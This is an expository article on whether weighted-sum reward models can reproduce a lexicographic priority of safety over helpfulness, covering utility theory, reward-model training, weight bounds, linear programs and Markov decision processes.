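# Approximating lexicographic orderings with large finite weights in reward models

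## Lexicographic orders and reward models

A lexicographic order puts several criteria in a fixed order of priority and ranks any two options by the most important criterion on which they differ. The name comes from dictionaries, where "azure" is listed before "bad" because a comes before b, whatever letters follow. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give the example of someone who compares computers on memory and considers screen resolution only to break ties.

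Some designers of AI systems want to rank safety lexicographically above usefulness. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) suggest that a system's top priority could be to stay confined to its sandbox, with every other goal below that. But developers commonly steer a language model with a reward model, a network that gives each response a single real number, which has no separate levels of priority. The designer can only give the higher priority a large finite weight, add the weighted scores, and hope that the sum ranks responses as the lexicographic order would.

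Suppose a user asks for help with a locked online account. Graders score each response on v, the severity of any safety violation (0, 1 or 2), and on h, its helpfulness, from 0 to 1. Response A declines and names the provider's help page. Response B explains the official recovery process step by step. Response C explains a quick workaround that would also open other people's accounts.

| Response | Severity v | Helpfulness h | Lexicographic rank |
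|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 3 |

Severity is level 1, the highest priority, and helpfulness is level 2. A and B tie on severity, and B ranks above A because it is more helpful. C is the most helpful but ranks last because its severity is higher. Formally, each response is a vector (−v, h), in which larger entries are better. One vector ranks above another if it has the larger entry at the first position where they differ.

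A and C form a conflict pair because A is better on the higher level and C is better on the lower. B and C form another. Only these pairs can show whether a rule follows the priority, since any rule that rewards both safety and helpfulness will rank B above A.

### Why one number may not be enough

The real numbers have the Archimedean property: enough copies of any positive amount exceed any other amount. Lexicographic values lack this property. A gain of 1 on level 2 alone is (0, 1), and n such gains make (0, n), which ranks below (1, 0) however large n is. In the example, no amount of extra helpfulness outweighs one avoided violation. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, therefore use "non-Archimedean" and "lexicographic" interchangeably.

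This mismatch does not rule out a real-valued score, because a score has to preserve only the ranking, not the sums. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that on some sets no real-valued score can preserve the ranking. The teaching notes *Chapter 1, Consumer Theory* trace his proof to a footnote in a 1954 paper.

No real-valued function can represent the lexicographic order on the unit square, the set of pairs (a, b) with both entries between 0 and 1. Suppose a function u did. For any first entry a, the pair (a, 1) ranks above (a, 0), so u(a, 0) and u(a, 1) are the ends of an interval on the real line. If a′ is larger than a, even its worst pair, (a′, 0), ranks above (a, 1), so the interval for a′ lies wholly to the right of the interval for a. The intervals for different first entries therefore never overlap. Dean points out in *Utility Maximization 2* that each interval contains a rational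 number. Because the rationals are countable, there can be only countably many such intervals, but there are uncountably many first entries between 0 and 1, so u cannot exist.

Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) gives the general condition. A real-valued function can represent a complete and transitive ranking if and only if, counting tied options as one, some countable set of options is dense in the order, meaning that a member of the set lies between any two options outside it. The rationals are such a set for the real line. In the lexicographic plane, the set would have to contain different options for each value of the first coordinate. There are uncountably many such values, so no countable set is dense and no real-valued function represents the order.

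A single real-valued reward can represent the lexicographic order in the running example because severity takes only three values, and each can have its own interval on the real line. Debreu's argument applies when the top-priority score varies continuously, as a probability of harm does.

### Uncertain outcomes

Consequences are often uncertain. The same recovery instructions may reach the owner of the account or a thief. Decision theorists represent such a prospect as a lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes, and ask how an agent should rank lotteries. The standard answer comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, who put four axioms on the ranking:

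- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if a first lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Continuity: an outcome or lottery ranked between two others is exactly as good as some mixture of those two.

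A ranking satisfies all four if and only if one can assign each outcome a real number, its utility, such that the ranking orders lotteries by expected utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Lexicographic preferences violate Continuity. A lexicographic ranking might compare lotteries by expected severity first and use expected helpfulness to break ties. If A and B have severity 0, C has severity 1, and B is more helpful than A, then B ranks first, A second and C third. A lottery that gives B with probability α and C otherwise has expected severity 1 − α, so it ranks below A whenever α is less than 1. At α = 1 the lottery is simply B and ranks above A. Continuity requires some α at which the lottery ties with A, but none exists. Shakerinava and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that any "infinitely bad" outcome violates the axiom.

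Whether this counts against lexicographic preferences or against the Continuity axiom is disputed. Blume and colleagues report the complaint that Continuity is assumed more for mathematical convenience than because it describes how people behave. In the axiom's favour, people do accept tiny risks of disaster for small gains, as when they drive across town for better bread. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

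In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that without Continuity, the other three axioms still imply that lotteries are ranked by expected utility, but the utility of an outcome is a vector, and the expected vectors are compared lexicographically. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered lexicographic utility earlier, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025). An agent that rejects Continuity as a requirement but keeps the other axioms therefore ranks lotteries either by a single expected utility or by several in strict order of priority.

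Blume and colleagues sketch a proof that constructs the levels one at a time. The first level is a linear score that never contradicts the agent's strict preferences, though it may leave ties. The second is a score that does the same among the tied lotteries, and so on until only lotteries between which the agent is indifferent remain tied. With n possible outcomes the lotteries fill a space of n − 1 dimensions, and each level removes one dimension, so n − 1 levels always suffice. With infinitely many outcomes the list of levels may be infinite, a case the theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* does not cover because it is stated for finitely many levels.

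Two levels are often enough. Blume and colleagues describe an investor, from work by the economist John Chipman, who minimises the probability of ruin and maximises expected wealth only among gambles with equal probabilities of ruin. The vector (−v, h) works the same way, with expected severity ranked first. It treats a 10% chance of a severity-2 violation and a 20% chance of a severity-1 violation as equally bad. A designer who wanted avoiding grave violations to take strict priority over avoiding mild ones would need a third level.

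Uncertainty also makes Debreu's argument apply again. Severity has three values, but expected severity can be any number between 0 and 2. The possible pairs of expected severity and expected helpfulness fill a rectangle, and no real-valued function on a rectangle reproduces the lexicographic order.

### Training and using a reward model

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, describe the usual construction. Developers take a language model that has already been through its general training on text and add a component that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The training data are comparisons: for each prompt, a response y⁺ that a person preferred and a response y⁻ that the person rejected. (In some datasets an AI system does the judging.)

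The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of choosing one response over another depends on the difference in their scores:

P(y⁺ chosen over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the data:

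Loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ].

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 2 gives about 88%, and a difference of 5 gives about 99.3%, but no finite difference gives 100%. A lexicographic rule requires the safer response to win every time, which would take an infinite difference, so the size of the difference the network actually produces depends on the data and the training.

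In practice, one score often has to represent several values. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on a public dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Of the test items that at least one of the two single-purpose models judged correctly, the combined model also got right, on average, 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This is a demanding standard, since two models with opposite leanings will between them get most items right. Still, the results suggest that combining both values into one score reduces accuracy even without a requirement that one take strict priority.

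Developers then train a second model, the policy, to produce responses that score well. Left to pursue the score alone, the policy may drift into odd text that happens to please the reward model, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ].

Both averages are over responses that the policy π generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when π and π₀ are identical and grows as π favours responses that π₀ would rarely give. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly J penalises this divergence. The policy that maximises J multiplies each response's probability under π₀ by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Doubling both r and β leaves this policy unchanged, so the size of a reward is meaningful only relative to β.

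### Three questions about r = h − W·v

The simplest way to put the priority of the example into one number is

r = h − W·v,

where W is the weight on severity. Helpfulness has weight 1, so W is also the weight ratio, the weight of a level divided by the weight of the next level down. With W = 0.5 the scores of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.45, which puts C above A and gets the order wrong. With W = 10 the score of C falls to −9.05 and the order comes out right. How large W has to be depends on two quantities: the gap in severity, meaning the smallest non-zero difference that occurs (here 1), and the range of helpfulness, meaning the largest difference that occurs (also 1).

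"Can one number stand in for a lexicographic order?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

On a finite set of options, some real-valued function always represents the lexicographic order. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by repeatedly removing the worst remaining options and scoring each option by the round in which it is removed. In their example, a visitor to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The seats receive the scores 1 to 2,000. Debreu showed that no real-valued function represents the lexicographic order on the unit square.

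A weighted sum can represent the lexicographic order in the cinema example, where the score of a seat is 50 × (row − 1) + (51 − column), with a weight of 50 on the row. But some lexicographic orders can be represented by a real-valued function and still not by a weighted sum. An exercise in Fishburn uses pairs whose first entry is a rational number between 0 and 1 and whose second entry is any positive whole number. Because there are only countably many such pairs, a real-valued function for their lexicographic order exists. Yet for any finite weight on the first entry, some two pairs have first entries so close together and second entries so far apart that the sum ranks them in the wrong order. If the entries are swapped so that the whole number comes first, a weight of 2 on it is enough.

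A weighted sum that matches the lexicographic order when outcomes are known can depart from it when they are uncertain. With W = 10, the reward ranks A, B and C correctly. But a gamble that gives B with probability 96% and C with probability 4% has an expected reward of 0.96 × 0.7 − 0.04 × 9.05, or 0.31, which is higher than the 0.2 for a certain A. The lexicographic order puts A first, because A carries no risk of a violation. Maximizing expected reward means accepting a risk of up to about 5% in exchange for the extra helpfulness of B, or about 0.05% with W = 1,000. Expected reward satisfies Continuity at every finite W, so the accepted risk shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero.

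## When a weighted sum reproduces the order exactly

If there is no uncertainty about the scores of two responses, the weight needed to rank them correctly follows from one inequality. Suppose the first response is better on level 1 by a gain g and worse on level 2 by a loss l. The weighted sum places the first response higher if W·g is larger than l, which means

W > l / g.

Any positive W ranks non-conflict pairs correctly, so a weighted sum reproduces the lexicographic order if and only if W exceeds l/g for every conflict pair. In a finite set, one of these ratios is the largest, and any W above it works.

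In the account-recovery example, choosing A over C gives up 0.75 of helpfulness to avoid one unit of severity, a ratio of 0.75. The ratio for B and C is 0.25. W must therefore exceed 0.75, which is why a weight of 0.5 put C above A but still ranked B above C.

A designer rarely has the full list of responses in advance. But no loss on level 2 can be larger than the range of level 2, and no gain on level 1 can be smaller than the gap of level 1, so it is enough that

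W > range of level 2 / gap of level 1.

Both quantities are 1 in the running example, so any W above 1 correctly ranks every response that graders can score. At W = 1, a harmless but useless response (v = 0, h = 0) ties with a perfectly helpful one of severity 1, since both score 0. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) gives the time technicians spend on repairs strict priority over the cost of vehicles. It sets the weight on repair time to a computed bound plus 1, and the extra 1 prevents the same kind of tie.

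The threshold for W depends on how people produce the scores and on the scale they use. If three graders rate each response and the developer averages their severity ratings, the gap shrinks from 1 to 1/3, so W has to exceed 3. With n graders, W has to exceed n. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, every threshold is a hundred times higher.

The bound, range divided by gap, can be far larger than the weight a particular set of responses needs. Suppose graders score severity in tenths and there are three responses, with severity and helpfulness of (0, 0.5), (0.1, 0.52) and (2, 1). The range of helpfulness is 0.5 and the gap in severity is 0.1, so the bound is 5. The three conflict ratios are 0.2, 0.25 and about 0.253, so a weight of 0.26 is enough. The bound covers the case where the two responses closest in severity are also the furthest apart in helpfulness, but in this set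 the closest two differ in helpfulness by only 0.02.

### Infinitely many options

On an infinite set there may be no largest ratio, even if every score lies between fixed limits. For any W, the unit square contains the pairs (0.5 + ε, 0) and (0.5, 1) for some positive ε smaller than 1/W. The lexicographic order ranks the first pair higher, but the weighted sum ranks it lower because the extra W·ε is less than 1. With W = 1,000 and ε = 0.0005, the weighted sums are 500.5 and 501. A larger W only moves the error to pairs whose first entries are closer together. There is no smallest gap between first entries in the square because they can be arbitrarily close, as can probabilities of harm.

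A weighted sum can still reproduce the order without a minimum gap on level 1 if level 2 varies in proportion to level 1. Suppose the only options are the pairs (a, −2a), with a anywhere between 0 and 1, so that each unit gained on level 1 lowers level 2 by two units. First entries can again be arbitrarily close, but every conflict ratio equals 2, so any W above 2 reproduces the order. Some finite weight reproduces the order whenever the ratios have a finite upper bound. They have one if the set of options is finite, or if level 1 has a minimum gap and level 2 has a finite range.

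Whole numbers on level 1 supply a gap of 1 even if there are infinitely many of them, which is why a weight of 2 was enough for Fishburn's pairs with the whole number first. When level 2 has no upper limit, no weight is enough: for any W, the pair (0, b) outscores (1, 0) once b exceeds W. This could happen if helpfulness were a count of completed tasks, with no maximum. A nonlinear score still works. One can use

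u(a, b) = a + σ(b),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. It increases with b but always stays strictly between 0 and 1, so it breaks ties correctly and can never make up for a difference of 1 in a. The pair (1, 0) scores 1.5, while (0, b) scores less than 1 for every b.

Pairs of rational numbers between 0 and 1 are another case where a real-valued function succeeds and a weighted sum fails. Fishburn's example, with an unbounded whole number as the second entry, might suggest that the unboundedness is to blame. It is not. The argument from the unit square applies unchanged with a rational ε, so no weighted sum works even when both entries are bounded. Because the pairs are countable, though, one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, in any sequence, and define

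u(x) = the sum of 2^(−n) over every pair n that ranks below x.

If x ranks above y, then y and everything below y are also below x. The sum for x therefore contains every term in the sum for y plus at least one more. This proves that a suitable function exists, but the function would make a poor reward. The numbering is arbitrary, so the size of a difference between two scores carries no information about the options.

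The table assumes that every combination of the listed scores can occur.

| Level 1 | Level 2 | Does a weighted sum work? | Does any real-valued function work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | Real numbers from 0 to 1 | Yes, if W > 1 | Yes |
| Whole numbers | All real numbers | No | Yes, for example a + σ(b) |
| Rationals from 0 to 1 | Rationals from 0 to 1 | No | Yes |
| Real numbers from 0 to 1 | Real numbers from 0 to 1 | No | No |

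### More than two levels

With several levels, a small gain on one level may come with losses on all the levels below it at once. Let w₁, w₂, …, w_K be the weights from the highest level to the lowest. The weights are large enough if, for each level i,

wᵢ · (gap of level i) > wᵢ₊₁ · (range of level i+1) + … + w_K · (range of level K).

Consider K levels, each with N grades from 0 to N − 1. The gap is 1 and the range is N − 1 on every level. Starting from the bottom, the smallest whole-number weight is w_K = 1. The next weight up must exceed N − 1, so it is N. The one above that must exceed (N − 1)·N + (N − 1), which is N² − 1, so it is N². Continuing in this way gives

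wᵢ = N^(K−i).

If every combination of grades can occur, these are the smallest whole-number weights that work, because each exceeds the largest possible loss from all lower-priority criteria by exactly 1. They are also the place values of a number written in base N. Suppose graders mark each response from 0 to 9 on safety, accuracy and helpfulness, in that order of priority. The weights are then 100, 10 and 1, and the score is the three grades read as a decimal number. A response with grades (3, 0, 0) scores 300 and beats one with grades (2, 9, 9), which scores 299.

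The top weight must exceed the total points available from all lower levels, not just the level directly below. Accuracy can add up to 90 points and helpfulness up to 9, so the weight on safety must be greater than 99. A weight of 91 exceeds the maximum for accuracy alone, but it gives (3, 0, 0) a score of 273 and (2, 9, 9) a score of 281, which reverses their correct order.

When levels have different numbers of grades, the weight of each level is the product of the numbers of grades on all the levels below it, just as an hour counts for 60 × 60 seconds. Osborne and Rubinstein's cinema is the simplest case, with only one lower level. Each row has 50 seats, so the row gets a weight of 50.

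These weights grow exponentially with the number of levels. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (Tellache, Meunier and Parmentier, 2022) studies airlines that assign monthly schedules by seniority. The software maximises the satisfaction of the most senior pilot, then that of the second most senior without making the first worse off, and so on, so every pilot is a level. With m pilots, a weight of M^(m−i) on pilot i reproduces the seniority order, where M is an upper bound on any pilot's score. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 99 and there are 150 pilots, M is 100 and the largest weight is 100^149, a 1 followed by 298 zeros. Tellache and colleagues cite earlier researchers who had ruled out such weights for realistic numbers of pilots because of limited numerical precision. Their method instead compares vectors of scores lexicographically.

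A similar rule can work when scores are not whole numbers. Yager (1997), in *On the analytic representation of the Leximin ordering*, considered options that satisfy each of several constraints to some degree between 0 and 1. The leximin order ranks options by their worst score, breaks ties by their second-worst score, and so on, so it is a lexicographic order on each option's scores sorted from worst to best. For example, an option with scores 0.4 and 0.4 ranks above one with 0.3 and 0.9 because its worst score is higher.

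Yager's weights rely on a gap δ, the smallest difference between two unequal scores. Give the first level a weight of 1 and multiply by a factor q at each step down, so that the weights are 1, q, q² and so on. In the worst case a gain of δ on the first level comes with a loss of 1 on every later level, so the weights must satisfy

δ > q + q² + … + q^(K−1).

For any number of levels, the right-hand side is less than q/(1 − q). It is therefore enough that q/(1 − q) is at most δ, which rearranges to

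q ≤ δ / (1 + δ).

The same condition covers gains on lower levels, because the weights on the gain and the losses all shrink by the same factor. With δ = 0.1, each weight can be 1/11 of the one before. The weighted sums in the leximin example above are then 0.4 + 0.4/11, or about 0.436, and 0.3 + 0.9/11, or about 0.382.

For N equally spaced grades between 0 and 1, Yager's factor gives the same weight ratios as the base-N rule. The gap δ between adjacent grades is 1/(N − 1), so q = 1/N. With ten grades, the weights are again in the proportion 100 : 10 : 1.

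### When only the best option matters

Many optimisation problems require only that the lexicographically best option get the highest weighted sum. This is easier to satisfy than reproducing the whole order, because only the conflict pairs that include the best option matter. In the account-recovery example, the best option is B, and its only conflict pair is with C, which has a ratio of 0.25. A weight of 0.5 wrongly puts C above A, but B still scores highest.

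With two levels, some finite weight makes the weighted sum rank the best option first if and only if the conflict ratios involving that option have a finite upper limit. *Lexicographic optima of a multicriterial problem* (Emelichev, Girlikh and Yanushkevich, 1997) also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two criteria. For more than two, it gives necessary conditions and sufficient conditions separately.

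The weights that find the best option can be much smaller than the general bounds. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) describes the standard choice for m ranked objectives, which gives objective i the weight B^(m−i) with B "sufficiently large". In the authors' tests, B = 2 was enough to give a lexicographically optimal schedule in the instances they solved within the time limit.

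For some problems, small ratios between weights are provably enough. One is matching, where the task is to choose connections in a network so that no two share an endpoint, as when an agency assigns each worker to at most one job. The lexicographic goal is to include as many of the heaviest connections as possible, then as many of the next heaviest, and so on. *Approximation by Lexicographically Maximal Solutions in Matching and Matroid Intersection Problems* (2021) proves that the lexicographic and maximum-weight solutions coincide once each distinct weight is more than twice the next one down, even if all the lighter connections together outweigh it. The factor is 2 because a connection has two endpoints, so including it can directly exclude at most one other chosen connection at each end. With three connections in a row, weighted 1, W and 1, one can choose either the middle one or both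 outer ones, and the middle one has the greater total weight only if W is above 2.

Linear programs are the most important case. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function over a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, such as a polygon. Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, proved that for every linear program with ranked objectives, some finite weights give exactly the lexicographically optimal solutions. This holds even though the region usually contains infinitely many points and the level-1 score often varies continuously over it, with no gap between its values.

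The unit square shows why this is consistent with Debreu's result. For the goal "maximise x, then y", the best point in the square is (1, 1), and the weighted sum is also highest there for every positive W. The weighted sum still misranks points elsewhere in the square, but the theorem concerns only the optimum.

The weight has to be larger in a region where the two levels conflict. One example is the four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.9, 1) and (0, 1). Its lexicographic optimum is (1, 0), the only point with x = 1. Moving from there along the slanted edge towards (0.9, 1) raises y by 10 for every unit of x lost, the best rate available in the region. Maximising W·x + y therefore gives (1, 0) whenever W is above 10. At W = 10 the whole slanted edge ties, and below that the maximum is at (0.9, 1). This rate is always finite at the lexicographic optimum of a polygon, because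 a polygon has finitely many edges.

Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, give an explicit weight. Write the constraints as Ax ≥ b and let c₁, …, c_k be the objectives to minimise in order of priority, with whole numbers in A and in the objectives. The weights N^(k−j) reproduce the lexicographic optima if

N ≥ 3 · Δ(A) · max ‖cⱼ‖₁.

Here Δ(A) is the largest absolute determinant of any square submatrix of A, and ‖cⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in cⱼ.

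The proof applies the gap-and-range argument to directions of movement instead of points:

1. From any feasible point that is not lexicographically optimal, there is an improving direction whose entries are whole numbers no larger than Δ(A) in absolute value.
2. One step in that direction changes each objective by a whole number, so any non-zero change is at least 1. By the choice of N, no change is larger than N/3.
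3. Suppose the first objective to change is number j. Its contribution to the weighted sum is at least N^(k−j), while all the later objectives together contribute less than half of that. The direction therefore improves the weighted sum too.

The converse holds by the same argument, so a point is optimal for the weighted sum exactly when it is lexicographically optimal. The slanted edge of the four-sided region is the constraint 10x + y ≤ 10, Δ(A) is 10, and each objective has norm 1. The formula gives N = 30, three times the true threshold.

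Unlike earlier weights of this kind, Sugishita and Carvalho's weight does not depend on b, the right-hand-side limits in the constraints, because changing b moves the edges of the region without tilting them. A firm that solves the same program every week with a new budget can therefore keep its weights. If the variables must be whole numbers, the bound is larger by a factor equal to the number of variables.

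### A disk, where no finite weight works

A curved region can have a lexicographic optimum that does not maximise the weighted sum for any finite weight. Suppose the options are the points of the unit disk x² + y² ≤ 1, and the goal is again to maximise x first and then y. The only point with x = 1 is (1, 0), so that is the optimum.

Maximising W·x + y instead gives the point on the circle that lies in the direction (W, 1) from the centre:

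x = W / √(W² + 1), y = 1 / √(W² + 1).

For large W, x falls short of 1 by about 1/(2W²) and y is too high by about 1/W.

| W | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7071 | 0.7071 |
| 10 | 0.9950 | 0.0995 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999995 | 0.0010 |

The circle is vertical at (1, 0), so moving up along it by a small amount t lowers x by only about t²/2. The weighted sum gains t and loses about W·t²/2, so it rises whenever t is less than about 2/W. Such a t exists however large W is. Moving back to (1, 0) loses t on level 2 and gains about t²/2 on level 1, so the conflict ratio is about 2/t, which has no upper limit as t approaches zero.

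The shortfall on level 1 shrinks with the square of W, so a designer who can accept a shortfall of one part in a million needs a W of only about 707.

A point is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other point is at least as good on every objective and better on one. It is properly efficient if there is also a finite limit on how much one objective can gain per unit lost on another. A weighted sum with positive weights can select only properly efficient points, so it cannot select (1, 0), which is efficient but not properly efficient. Rentmeesters, Tsai and Lin, in *Theory of lexicographic multi-criteria optimization*, explain how lexicographic optimisation differs from optimisation that considers only properly efficient points.

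Replacing the weighted sum with a curved function may not help either. Soland proved a lemma that, for any properly efficient point, there is a continuous, strictly increasing and strictly concave function (one with diminishing returns) whose unique maximum is at that point. He conjectured that this can fail for points that are efficient but not properly efficient, and *Proof of a conjecture with implications for multicriteria decision making* (2025) addresses this conjecture. It can fail on the disk because, at (1, 0), such a function loses value at a finite rate as x falls and gains value at a positive rate as y rises. Over short distances it therefore behaves much like a weighted sum, and the same small move along the circle increases its value.

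A function that is not concave can select the right point. The score

y − 2·√(1 − x)

has its only maximum on the disk at (1, 0). If x falls short of 1 by d, then y can be at most √(2d), which is less than the penalty of 2√d. The square root works because its slope becomes infinitely steep as x approaches 1, which no finite weight can imitate. Even so, this score finds only the optimum. By Debreu's argument, no real-valued function can rank all the points of the disk lexicographically.

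On the disk, the maximiser of the weighted sum approaches the lexicographic optimum as W grows. With three levels and weights W², W and 1, it may not. Suppose the options are (0, 0, 0) and all triples (−t², t, −0.2) with t between 0 and 1. The lexicographic optimum is (0, 0, 0), because it ties with the triple at t = 0 on the first two levels and is better on the third. Its weighted score is 0, but the other triples score −W²t² + W·t − 0.2, which reaches 0.05 at t = 1/(2W). For every W of at least 0.5, the maximiser is therefore a triple that is 0.2 worse on the third level, and this error stays the same as W grows, while the errors on the first two levels vanish.

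Making the top weight grow faster fixes the problem in this example. With weights W³, W and 1, the best of the other triples scores 1/(4W) − 0.2, which is negative once W exceeds 1.25, so the weighted sum then chooses (0, 0, 0).

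## How risk and long horizons raise the weight needed

When the scores of every response are certain, a weight just above 1 is enough for the running example. Under risk the same weight permits a great deal. Suppose one option raises expected helpfulness by g and also raises the probability of a severity-1 violation by p. Its expected reward is higher whenever g is larger than W·p, which means

p < g / W.

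With W = 1.01, an agent that maximises expected reward will accept an added violation probability of up to 49.5% for a gain of 0.5. For a severity-2 violation, the limit is half as high. An agent that follows the lexicographic order will accept no added probability for any gain.

Since g/W is above zero at every finite W, no finite weight ranks all lotteries correctly, but for any finite set of lotteries some finite weight does, because expected scores obey the same inequality as certain ones. The earlier gamble between B (96%) and C (4%) gains 0.51 of expected helpfulness over a certain A and adds 0.04 of expected severity, so A ranks first when W is above 0.51/0.04 = 12.75. If the chance of C were 0.1%, W would have to exceed about 500. If probabilities are rounded to multiples of 0.001, unequal expected severities differ by at least 0.001, and any W above 1,000 ranks all such lotteries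 correctly, however many there are.

Making W infinite does not solve the problem. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs cure the disease, but they cause a fatal reaction with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If a death has infinite disutility, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. Any finite W ranks the drugs correctly, as does a lexicographic comparison, which keeps the probability of death as a finite number on a separate level.

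### The Safety First axiom

Shakerinava and colleagues turn the refusal of all added risk into an axiom, which they call Safety First. It concerns one outcome, o†, which they interpret as a critical safety failure. For any lotteries L and M over safe outcomes, and any probability ε above zero,

ε·o† + (1 − ε)·L ranks below M.

This holds however good L is and however poor M is. The weighted reward breaks the axiom at every finite W.

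The axiom also settles how many levels the ranking needs, which Hausner's theorem leaves open. Shakerinava and colleagues assume Completeness, Transitivity and Independence for all lotteries, but Continuity only for lotteries over safe outcomes. They also assume that at least two safe outcomes do not tie. They prove that a ranking meets these conditions together with Safety First exactly when it has a utility with two levels:

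- a safe outcome o has utility (0, u(o)), where u is an ordinary real-valued utility;
- the failure o† has utility (−1, 0).

The expected value on level 1 is then minus the probability of failure.

The main step of the proof compares two lotteries with safety probabilities α and β, where α is larger. Both give o† with probability at least 1 − α, and by Independence we can remove this common part. What remains of the first lottery is entirely safe, while what remains of the second still has some chance of o†, so Safety First ranks the second lower. If α and β are equal, only the safe parts are left to compare.

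The theorem assumes all failures are equally bad, so it applies to the running example only if graders merge severities 1 and 2. It also allows any multiple of level 1 to be added to level 2, because level 2 matters only when level 1 is tied. The vectors (−v, h − W·v) and (−v, h) therefore rank lotteries the same way. The weighted reward, h − W·v, can serve as the second level for any W, but it cannot replace the first.

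An appendix to the same paper compares lexicographic optimisation with two common alternatives. A constraint sets a maximum risk δ and then optimises everything else. A penalty adds the risk, multiplied by a weight, to the cost. The three methods can choose three different options, as in this variant of the account-recovery example:

| Option | Violation probability | Expected helpfulness | Expected reward at W = 1,000 |
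|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Help after an identity check | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Help at once | 0.001 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

Under the lexicographic order, the best action is to decline. Under a constraint that allows a probability of up to 0.001, it is to help immediately, because risk below the limit does not lower the score. If the limit were zero, declining would be best under the constraint too. Under the penalty, the best action is the identity check.

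Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to reach a target near an unsafe region. The lexicographic path goes around the region, while the penalty path is shorter but passes through it. Whether the penalty path enters the region depends on the weight. Suppose the region is a square and the safe path goes around one corner. Cutting the corner saves at most about 0.41 units of distance for each unit travelled inside the square, so any penalty per unit above that gives the safe path.

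The paper's theorems concern rewards that someone specifies without knowing the environment. The paper concedes that a simpler scalar reward may be enough for a specific task if the environment is known and fixed.

### Finite decision processes

The standard model of an agent in a known environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state and reward. A reward received after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The process is finite if it has finitely many states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is deterministic and stationary if it always chooses the same action in the same state.

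In every finite process with discounting, a large enough weight makes the best policy for the weighted reward lexicographically optimal. For example, a process with 10 states and 3 actions has 3^10, or 59,049, deterministic stationary policies, each with an expected total helpfulness and an expected total severity from each starting state. Comparing these policies in pairs gives finitely many conflict ratios, and any W above the largest ratio ranks all the policies in lexicographic order.

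For an ordinary reward, a standard theorem guarantees that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, so no policy that randomises or changes its behaviour over time can do better. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for lexicographic rewards, provided that every level has a discount factor below 1. The two optima are therefore the same.

This argument applies only to the optimal policy. A finite weight will still rank some randomised policies in the wrong order, because a policy can take a risky action with arbitrarily small probability. Some points in the linear programming polygons were likewise in the wrong order.

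Even a small process can require a very large weight. Suppose an agent can either attempt a task worth one unit of helpfulness or do nothing. The attempt causes a violation only if 20 safeguards fail one after another, each with probability 1/2. The process needs little more than one state per safeguard. Ignoring discounting, the two policies differ in violation probability by 2^(−20), or one in 1,048,576, so W must exceed 1,048,576 for the agent to do nothing. In general, a difference this small can require a weight of about a million times the range of h.

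Each additional safeguard adds one state and doubles the weight needed. With 30 safeguards, W must exceed a billion. Making the task safer makes the lexicographic order harder to imitate, because a smaller risk still has to outweigh the whole benefit of the task. A designer also has to know the probabilities to calculate the weight. A weight calculated for 20 safeguards is too small once someone adds another.

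### A finite penalty when nothing is random

In a deterministic system, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so small probabilities are not a problem. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty on failure is enough for such systems under fairly mild conditions, even with infinitely many states.

Their theorem distinguishes states that have failed from states in which failure has become unavoidable, such as when a car is heading for a wall too fast to stop. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that a system that leaves the kernel fails within some maximum time T. Under these assumptions, there is a finite threshold p* such that, for every penalty above p*, every optimal controller avoids failure when the system starts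 inside the kernel and earns the highest return that any safe controller can.

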